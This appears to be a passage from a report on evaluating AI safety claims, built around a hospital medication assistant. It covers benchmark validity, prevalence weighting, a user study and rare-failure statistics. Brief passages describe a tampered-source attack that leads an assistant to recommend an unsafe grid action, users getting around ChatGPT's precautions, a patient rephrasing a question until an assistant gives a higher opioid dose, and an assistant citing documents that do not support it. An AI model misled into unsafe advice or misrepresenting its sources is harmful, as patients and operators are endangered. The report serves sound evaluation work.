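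The researchers had told the models to mention crisis resources only if danger was imminent, so they counted Sonnet's checks as interference. But many therapists would want to follow up when a client mentions self-harm. A lower score could therefore reflect better care, and the study's score may have a validity problem.

No human clinician graded the replies. The grading models also agreed least on some of the points that mattered most. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, whose general form is

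κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Kappa was 0.87 for acknowledging distress, 0.27 for appropriate therapy and almost exactly 0 for avoiding false reassurance. On appropriate therapy, the grader Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average mark of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. When Suhas BN and colleagues read the disputed cases, they found that Opus took the exposure exercise into account, whereas GPT-5.4 graded the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5.4 would have found little wrong.

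The experiments are good evidence that warmth scores can hide large differences on other measures. They are weaker evidence that safety training causes these differences. They involve no real patients, so they can't establish that anyone would be harmed.

The hospital could face a milder form of the same problem. A patient who has just started an antidepressant writes that she feels slightly sick, which is common in the first weeks. If the assistant tells her to stop the tablets and go to the emergency department, its answer will sound careful and pass a check for caution, but she might abandon a treatment she needs.

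### Safety scores and general ability

Another way to check validity is to see what else a score rises and falls with. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many safety benchmarks were tracking how capable a model is in general. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of ability, which covered subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine. They standardised the scores, put them in a table B with one row per model, and found the weighting of the benchmarks, PC₁, along which the models differed most. The ability score of model i is then

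abilityᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models. The researchers compared it with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the models and is 100% when the rankings are identical.

Two popular tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its operators' goals, were close to tests of ability. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades conversations, had a 79% correlation with ability, and scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a 62% correlation. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench rankings also had an 80% correlation with the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which they called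 safetywashing.

This result matters more to people who fund safety research than to the hospital. An assistant that knows more pharmacology will probably make fewer mistakes about doses, so a valid test of dangerous answers should correlate with medical ability. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Their models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones.

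In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks and included safetywashing among the newer concerns. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is meant to measure, such as bias, refusal or reasoning. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and agree less with benchmarks of other concepts (discriminant validity).

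Benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Some may be poor tests, but Desai and colleagues note that developers may also have defined a word like "bias" in different, equally valid ways. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, agreed more than benchmarks of the same concept did. A buyer therefore can't assume that two benchmarks labeled "safety" are interchangeable.

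BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. This is probably because the correct answer to many BBQ questions, such as the one about the two patients, is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model that reads carefully will find that answer whatever biases it has elsewhere. According to Desai and colleagues, this accuracy score is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases.

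Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human graders or several turns of conversation, so tests of that kind may fare better. Their method is also limited because two benchmarks can agree by sharing the same flaw, and the hospital could then conclude nothing about patients from their agreement.

### Designing a test around validity

One constructive response to these criticisms is to start with the property to be measured and design the test around it. *Measurement to Meaning*, by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), offers a "validity-centered framework for AI evaluation". Desai and colleagues list it among the works that have begun to use convergent and discriminant validity to design benchmarks as well as to criticize them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks and provides a checklist for building more valid ones.

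Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, split the work into four levels. Applied to the hospital, they might look like this:

1. The background concept is the loose idea of dangerous advice about medicines.
2. The systematized concept is an exact definition, such as "an answer that would lead a patient who follows it to take an unsafe dose or combination, or to delay urgent care".
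3. The measurement instrument is the set of questions, the grading instructions and the graders.
4. The measurements are the marks for individual answers.

Wallach and colleagues observe that AI developers tend to choose a measurement instrument without first defining exactly what it should measure. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) mentions instructions that ask crowdworkers to label outputs as stereotyping or not, without defining stereotyping. An exact definition would let the hospital's pharmacists see that the vendor's rule ignored delays in care and object before anyone ran the test.

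Yu and colleagues make ten similar recommendations. Among other things, they want developers to say which harms a benchmark covers and whose values decided what counts as harm, to justify any severity scale, to report how well the graders agree, to weight results by how common each kind of request is, and to revise the benchmark with the people it affects.

They applied their checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark whose risk categories come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its automated grader agreed well with human raters (kappa of 0.86). But a language model wrote most of the prompts, which people then reviewed, and each prompt tested a single turn. A benchmark developer can therefore define risk and grade responses well but still use weak prompts.

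The trial benchmark for teenagers' mental health was harder to grade. Its automated grader matched an expert exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items. Most disagreements arose when the expert inferred a meaning that the message did not state. The benchmark's careful design exposed this weakness but did not remove it, and the weakness is serious in a test about distressed teenagers, who may not say directly what is wrong.

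Even with perfect grading, the marks would match what experts believe is dangerous, and experts can be wrong about what patients do with an answer. A pharmacist may pass a correct explanation of a tapering dose, in which a patient takes fewer tablets each week, but a patient may still read the schedule backwards. To find out whether this happens, the hospital would need evidence about patients, such as follow-up calls or readmission records. Yu and colleagues found few benchmarks that tie their scores to such outside measures. They named MEDFAIR, which links fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance, as a notable exception.

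Suppose the hospital's pharmacists regraded the 1,000 answers from the vendor's test under an agreed definition, checked how patients understood them, and found nothing dangerous. The hospital could then accept that the score measures safety on those 1,000 questions, but it would still not know whether its own patients ask similar ones.

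## Representativeness: from test items to a system in use

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, which for the hospital means in conversations with its own patients. To judge it, the hospital needs an operational profile of the assistant, which lists the inputs and conditions that occur in use and how often each occurs. The profile might record how many conversations are about missed doses, how many patients write in a second language, and how many write at night.

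The vendor's test can differ from use because patients ask other questions. It may also have left out parts of the system around the model, such as the filter. And the test ends when the assistant answers, but a patient may then misread or ignore that answer. The vendor could write better questions and switch on the filter, but it would have to involve some people to find out what patients do with an answer.

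According to a count cited by Weidinger and colleagues, less than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

### How often each kind of question comes up

Suppose the questions fall into K kinds, and the assistant fails on them at rates f₁ to f_K. If w₁ to w_K are the shares of each kind in the test and p₁ to p_K are the shares in use, then

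failure rate in the test = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K

failure rate in use = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p_K f_K

The two rates are sure to agree only if each kind of question makes up the same share of the test as of the hospital's conversations, or if the assistant fails equally often on every kind. Suppose ten of the vendor's 1,000 questions are about blood thinners, but 5% of the hospital's conversations are. The hospital would have 100 such conversations a day, and the test would include only ten answers on the subject.

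The team that reviewed 210 safety benchmarks applied the same idea to published refusal rates. For each category of risky message, they calculated

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

where prevalence is the category's share of real messages. They took the refusal rates from AIR 2024, the benchmark built on regulations and company policies, which its developers describe in *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024). The prevalences came from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations with a public chatbot whose users agreed to publication. OpenAI's moderation software had flagged the messages in each category.

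Here is the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku. The model dates from early 2024, so the figures only illustrate the method.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of messages | Not refused, per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

For sexual content, the calculation is (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115, or 1,150 messages in 100,000. The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are only about four percentage points apart, but the model would let through nearly ten times as many sexual messages as violent ones because people send so many more of them.

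These numbers depend heavily on whose messages one counts. *WildChat* gives the same breakdown for ShareGPT, which contains conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. There, the software flagged 0.08% of messages as sexual and 0.06% as violent. At those rates, the same model would let through about 16 sexual messages and 9 violent ones per 100,000. Neither collection resembles the questions of patients who have just left hospital, so the hospital would need a profile of its own patients' messages.

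The reviewers say their calculation preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, because the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when a buyer adds the categories up. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of prompts and the smaller Llama 3 model 82.9%, so Opus looks safer. But Opus was weaker on sexual content, by far the most common category in *WildChat*. At the prevalences in *WildChat*, and assuming no message belongs to two categories, Opus would let through about 2,000 messages per 100,000 and Llama about 1,370. A buyer may therefore need an operational profile even to choose between two products.

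The reviewers suggest that developers could draw test prompts in proportion to real traffic. That would make the overall score easier to interpret, but it would waste most of the test on common requests. A set of 1,000 prompts with the same mix as *WildChat* would contain an average of 0.5 prompts about self-harm. The hospital would do better to include many questions of every dangerous kind, then weight the results by each kind's share of real traffic.

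Reweighting can't correct for differences within a category. AIR 2024's developers wrote prompts whose risky intention would be clear to a human reader. Real users often write vaguely, mix languages and change the subject. One *WildChat* user asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed and then asked for web page code. A model's refusal rate on clear, self-contained prompts may be higher or lower than its rate on messages like these.

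The formula is also of little use when a system never fails its test. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a successor to the 2024 benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on prompts about depicting violence. Multiplying a failure rate of zero by any prevalence gives zero. The same happens with the vendor's test, which found no dangerous answers. Before the hospital can use its profile, it has to replace that zero with an upper limit on the failure rate.

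### Why exposure is not harm

The table counts exposure, meaning how often someone sends a risky message and gets something other than a refusal. AIR 2024's automated grader gives 0 for help with the risky request, 0.5 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for a refusal, and the refusal rate counts only the 1s. The 1,150 therefore include evasive but harmless replies, as well as some that nobody would object to, since moderation software can flag a novelist's love scene. Like a plain error rate, the table also does not account for severity.

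Estimating harm requires more factors than exposure alone, which the reviewers illustrate with copyright. They imagine a platform that receives 3.65 million queries a year, about 1% of which try to get around the model's rules. If the model fails on 0.6% of those attempts, it fails about 219 times a year. The reviewers estimate that 0.2% of infringements reach court, where a typical award is $31,591. The expected cost is therefore about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

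They present this as an order-of-magnitude exercise, and its inputs are rough. They had no figure for the share of rule-breaking attempts that involve copyright, so they counted every attempt. Their typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few awards in the millions would push up. Still, they state each assumption, so someone with better data can replace it.

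For the hospital, a similar chain would be

patients harmed per day = 2,000 × P(dangerous answer) × P(patient follows it) × P(injury if followed)

A benchmark helps estimate only the probability of a dangerous answer. The chain also omits patients who come to harm because they misunderstood a correct answer.

Exposure also grows with a product's reach. In the reviewers' trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury. The reviewers assumed that many more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude, so they estimated 46,200 such replies a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5. The difference in reach gives a regulator reason to look at the more popular product first, but it doesn't help a parent choose between the two.

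### The rest of the system

AIR 2024 treats the model as the entire system, as its developers acknowledge, and counts a refusal to give medical or pharmaceutical advice as the safe response. That may be reasonable for a general chatbot, but the hospital is buying its assistant to give such advice. The Claude 3 models refused less than 20% of prompts asking for advice in regulated fields, which the benchmark's developers reported as a gap in safety. A hospital assistant that closed this gap completely would refuse every request for medical advice and be useless to the hospital.

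Extra components can also create new problems. A database of medicines should reduce invented facts, but *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that it can also increase misplaced confidence. A system may cite a document that doesn't support its conclusion, which the article calls "legitimacy laundering". If the assistant gives a wrong dose with a link to an official leaflet, the patient has more reason to believe it. A pharmacist grading the text would catch the wrong dose but would not learn how much the link increased the patient's trust.

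*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", describes how tests differ from working systems in critical infrastructure, which includes power, water, transport and healthcare. The researchers, who work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue that AI security research often assumes offline evaluation, transparent models, controlled test environments and attackers with limited means. Operators, however, have to keep their services running while they depend on models they can't inspect, connect them to old equipment, and respond to faults quickly. The researchers call this difference the research-practice mismatch.

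They illustrate the danger with an imagined electricity grid. An operator uses a vendor's assistant to sort incidents and suggest actions, and the assistant searches manuals, incident tickets and the vendor's notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired engineer accepts it because it seems to fit the procedure. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the same false information and delays the recovery. The model could have performed perfectly in a test that used untampered documents.

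The scenario is invented, and the paper is a qualitative synthesis of published work, so it explains how a failure could spread but not how often one does. Its most useful contribution for a buyer is five criteria: how quickly an operator can contain a fault after detecting it, how well people can understand the system's output, how well the system resists attack, how the operator controls risks from suppliers, and how the operator responds to incidents. Researchers can test resistance to attack before a purchase, but the speed of containment depends on the operator's own staff and contracts. If the hospital took an hour to switch off its assistant after discovering a fault, the assistant would have about 83 more conversations on average.

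### What people do with the answers

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action from five options, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

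The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

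| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group. On the course of action, the models alone averaged 56.3%, while people using them scored below 44.2% and did not differ significantly from the control group. Command R+ scored lowest for naming conditions alone and highest in conversation, although the differences between models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

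Participants left out information the models needed, and the models did not always give them the right advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16 of them. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One model reply correctly recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

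The participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than the models' percentage.

Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios had no relationship to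 the human scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action in all ten trials or in none.

The experiment is limited evidence about the hospital's assistant. The participants read about invented symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or might panic. The models are now old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, though they doubt that this will necessarily help users. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favors longer answers, and the participants gave short ones.

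The gap was about 12 points for the course of action, which matters more for safety than the name of the condition. Participants did no better or worse with a model than without one. The hospital should likewise compare its assistant with what patients do now, such as reading the leaflet or ringing the pharmacy.

### The assumptions behind a healthcare benchmark

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, use this experiment to work out where a benchmark loses its predictive value. They start from the fall from 95% to 34% in naming a relevant condition and divide the 61 points among three assumptions:

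| The benchmark assumes that | In the experiment | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Users describe a case as a doctor would | Descriptions were vague or incomplete | 12 |
| One question gets one answer | People and models talked back and forth | 19 |
| The model's answer is the result | A person decided what to do with it | 30 |

The table in the original study supports a similar division. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model gave its suggestions and at least 34 afterwards. The exact split deserves little weight because the causes can interact. For example, a vague first message does more damage if the model never asks a follow-up question. The human experiment, which Raman and colleagues call "deployment", was still a test with paid volunteers and written scenarios, so the losses in a real service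 could be larger or smaller.

Raman and colleagues separate task assumptions, which a developer can check against records of conversations, from outcome assumptions, which concern what people do afterwards. The first two rows of the table are task assumptions, which a developer can fix by building a more realistic benchmark. The last row is an outcome assumption, and they argue that only an experiment with people can test it. The poor performance of the simulated patients supports this argument, at least for the simulation method and models in that study.

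### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is documentation. Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards, on which a benchmark's designers record its assumptions once, so that anyone considering a system can compare them with the intended use. On a card for the vendor's test, the designers might state that engineers wrote the questions, each conversation had a single turn, and graders looked only at the text. The hospital could read the card in a few minutes and might avoid relying on an unsuitable test. But it can make the comparison only if it knows how its own patients behave.

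Raman and colleagues therefore recommend testing in stages. After comparing the card with the intended use, the hospital would collect real questions, measure how much worse the assistant does on them, and then study what patients do with the answers. It could begin with questions patients ask the pharmacy by phone. This work requires consent, protection of medical records and substantial staff time. At three minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 50 hours to grade 1,000 answers.

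Phone calls are an imperfect guide, because people may type questions at night that they would never phone a pharmacist about. The hospital can learn the true mix of questions only after patients start using the assistant, so it would have to revise its test questions after launch. Weidinger and colleagues recommend that developers use records of real use in this way to improve the tests they run before release.

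To study patients' decisions, the hospital could randomly give volunteers either the assistant or the usual leaflet and phone number, then ask them to explain how they would take their tablets. Bean and colleagues suggest starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only if those go well. The later stages give better evidence but put more people at risk. Precautions can also change what a trial measures. If a pharmacist checks every answer before a patient sees it, the hospital learns how the assistant and pharmacist perform together, not how the assistant performs alone.

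Payments to participants need not be the main expense. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298 people. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, plus 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. This comparison favours the user study, because HELM covered far more and the £2,900 excludes the seven doctors, the researchers and the software. Still, a hospital that can afford to provide an assistant to 2,000 patients a day can probably afford to test it with a few hundred volunteers first.

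Time is a harder constraint because models are replaced so quickly. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, but the journal article appeared almost 16 months later, by which time newer models had overtaken all three that they tested. The hospital would not have to wait for journal publication, but its vendor might still replace the model halfway through the trial. The contract could require the vendor to keep one version available until the trial ends, and to pay for a smaller repeat of the trial before any major update.

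A short trial could also miss changes in how much patients trust the assistant. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes "calibration debt", in which people rely on a system more and more after a run of good answers, even though the system has become no more reliable. The article offers this as a concept and does not measure it, but the hospital could check for it by interviewing patients again after several months.

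Even a well-designed trial is far better at finding common problems than rare ones. With 600 conversations, the hospital would almost certainly notice if a third of patients misunderstood their instructions. A dangerous answer that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have about a 6% chance of appearing in the trial.

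## Rare failures: how much a passed test can show

The assistant could pass the vendor's test and still fail too often, even if the 1,000 questions are a fair sample of what the hospital's patients will ask, each one stands for a whole conversation, and the graders recognise every dangerous answer. If it gave a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 2,000, it would have about a 61% chance of passing the test without a mistake. At that rate, the hospital's patients would get about one dangerous answer a day.

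### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of a dangerous answer in one conversation. If conversations are independent, the probability of n safe ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate that survives is the one for which

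(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper confidence bound. For the vendor's test, n is 1,000 and the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, 2,000 conversations a day would produce 6 dangerous answers. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the hospital can't determine that from the test.

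| Failure rate to rule out | Clean conversations needed | Days of the hospital's traffic | Dangerous answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 2 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 | 1 every 5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 1 every 50 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,500 | 1 every 500 days |

To show that fewer than 1 conversation in 100,000 goes dangerously wrong, the hospital would need about 300,000 conversations with no such failure, or 150 days of its traffic. A pharmacist grading them at three minutes each would need 15,000 hours, which is about eight years of full-time work.

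To have a good chance of passing, an assistant also has to be much better than the requirement. If its true rate of dangerous answers were 1 in a million, a tenth of the rate the hospital allowed, it would still have a 26% chance of giving at least one in 300,000 conversations. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would have needed a test of about 474,000 conversations to allow for one failure.

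### What breaks the formula

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test questions are often related. The vendor may have written 100 questions and had a language model reword each one ten times. If the assistant handles all ten versions of a question alike, the vendor has effectively run only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, or 60 dangerous answers a day. The effective number of independent trials is probably between 100 and 1,000, but it can't be worked out from the vendor's total. Failures on NIST's table problems were concentrated on particular questions, which suggests that the difference between total and independent trials can matter.

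Graders who miss failures weaken the bound too. If a grader catches a share s of the dangerous answers, the test limits only the rate of failures that the grader would catch, so

(1 − sp)ⁿ = 0.05, and p ≈ 3/(sn)

If the grader misses one dangerous answer in five, s is 0.8 and the bound rises from 6 dangerous answers a day to 7.5. This small correction holds only if the misses are spread evenly across hazards. For a hazard that the grader never recognises, s is zero and there is no bound.

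The formula also treats each conversation as a random draw from ordinary use, but someone who wants the assistant to fail chooses words deliberately. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that an adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Their example is ChatGPT, which was evaluated in detail for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. At the hospital, a patient who is dependent on opioids might rephrase a question about doses twenty times until the assistant agrees to a higher one. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations could then occur every time he uses that wording, and he could post it online for others.

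Finally, the assistant has to stay the same while the hospital counts failures. If the vendor replaces the model every 90 days, each version will handle at most 180,000 of the hospital's conversations. Even with no recorded failures, that would bound each version's failure rate at only about 1 in 60,000. Ten hospitals of the same size could pool their records and reach 300,000 conversations in 15 days, provided their patients and safeguards were similar enough.

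The setting can change even if the software does not. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can specify completely, and warn that it can shift over time into conditions the designers never considered. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers could become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them, so earlier test miles would no longer be a guide to the cars' safety. Similarly, patients who have learned to trust the assistant with minor questions could start asking it about emergencies.

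### What aircraft and car engineers found

Safety engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. A flight-critical component of a commercial aircraft should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion flights without a failure, or 30 billion hours. A thousand computers running continuously would need more than 3,000 years.

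Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at such levels. They considered reliability growth modelling as a way around the problem. In this method, engineers track how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, then project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli found that these models still required excessive testing.

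The other was redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail together on only one flight in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the levels of reliability required, because engineers would have to measure how often both versions fail together, which is too rare to observe. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply failure rates in the same way for a group of models that screens malicious inputs, and they state the same condition of independence. That condition is hard to meet for language models that may have learned from much of the same text.

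*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a similar warning that Littlewood and Strigini published in 1993 about software that needs ultra-high dependability. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level while recognising that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

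These results are about extremely low failure rates, so testing can still be useful to the hospital. It could check a target of 1 failure in 100,000 conversations with 150 days of careful observation, but it can't begin that observation until patients start using the assistant.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, did the calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to be compared with each of those rates:

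| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if the cars are 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

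The first row uses the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The other rows require more miles because they allow for failures. With x failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x times the estimated rate. Reducing it to 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileage in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

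A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the smallest of the mileages for deaths and about 500 years to cover the largest. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, and recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. The difficulty was mainly with deaths. For crashes of all kinds, their table shows that a million or two miles without a crash would have been informative.

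### A million safe miles

It is easy to read too much into a clean record, even for people who are arguing that testing is not enough. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate in the same operating domain is "probably" less than one in a million miles. At exactly that rate, the probability of a clean million miles is

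(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If a car drives a million miles without a failure, that record supports a claim of fewer than one failure per million miles with about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is about three failures per million miles. To support the original claim with 95% confidence, the car would have to drive 3 million miles without a failure.

"Probably" is a fair word for 63%, and Dalrymple and colleagues immediately add that such an inference depends on strong assumptions. The claim becomes misleading when someone repeats it without "probably". A vendor could likewise say that 1,000 clean answers show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A hospital director might take that as close to certain, even though an assistant that fails more often would have had up to a 37% chance of the same result.

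### Using what is known before the test

The rule of three uses only the test results. A hospital usually knows more, such as how the vendor built the assistant and how it performed elsewhere. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with the test results. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then adjusts these probabilities according to how likely the test results would be at each rate.

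A user who knows nothing might treat all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean conversations, the probability that the next m are clean too is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For the hospital, n is 1,000 and m is 2,000, so the chance of a first day without a dangerous answer is about one in three. Few people would start from such ignorance, since they would not expect a commercial assistant to give dangerous answers half the time. But the result gives an idea of how little 1,000 clean answers can establish on their own.

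Now suppose that the hospital has good reasons to be 90% sure that the assistant's failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and thinks that the rate is otherwise 1 in 1,000. Write a for the lower rate and b for the higher one. After n clean conversations, the probability of the lower rate is

0.9(1 − a)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − a)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ]

The hospital's confidence in the rate reaches 96% after 1,000 clean conversations and 99.4% after 3,000. The rule of three would require 300,000 clean conversations to support the same rate.

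This method needs fewer conversations because it assumes that a bad assistant would fail very often. If a bad assistant would fail in only 2 of every 100,000 conversations, then 3,000 clean conversations raise the hospital's confidence only from 90% to 90.3%. A short test can distinguish a good assistant from a terrible one, but hardly from one that fails twice as often. For that reason, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have worked on conservative versions of the method. The user specifies only a few beliefs about the failure rate, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior that fits them.

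Whether the conclusion is justified then depends on the basis for the 90% prior. Engineers often have a theory to support their priors. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. An engineer can now have good reason to trust a new bridge before any traffic crosses it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise might similarly allow conclusions to extend beyond the cases tested, but that researchers are still working towards one.

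They prefer mathematical guarantees. A developer would write down a model of the world and a definition of safety, and a verifier would then prove that the system meets the definition, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the hospital's assistant, the model would have to cover what patients do after reading an answer, and experiments such as Bean and colleagues' suggest that this is hard to predict. A proof might be more realistic for a narrow part of the system, such as a rule that it never displays a dose above the maximum in the medicines database.

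For now, the hospital's prior would have to come mainly from track records. The previous version's performance is useful evidence if the update was small, but it can be badly misleading if the vendor has changed the model. A prior that reflects the actual uncertainty about a new model might be so broad that it saves little testing.

### Forecasting from near misses

Another way to learn more from a test is to look at how close the model came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. The elicitation probability of a question is the chance that the model shows the behaviour of interest when asked it once. If the model happens to answer safely, a plain benchmark records a pass whether this chance is zero or 1 in 1,000.

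*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) forecasts rare behaviours from the extreme quantiles of these probabilities, that is, from the few questions most likely to produce the behaviour. Its forecasts cover general classes of behaviour, whereas Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the probability that a model produces one specific token (a word or part of a word) on artificially generated prompts.

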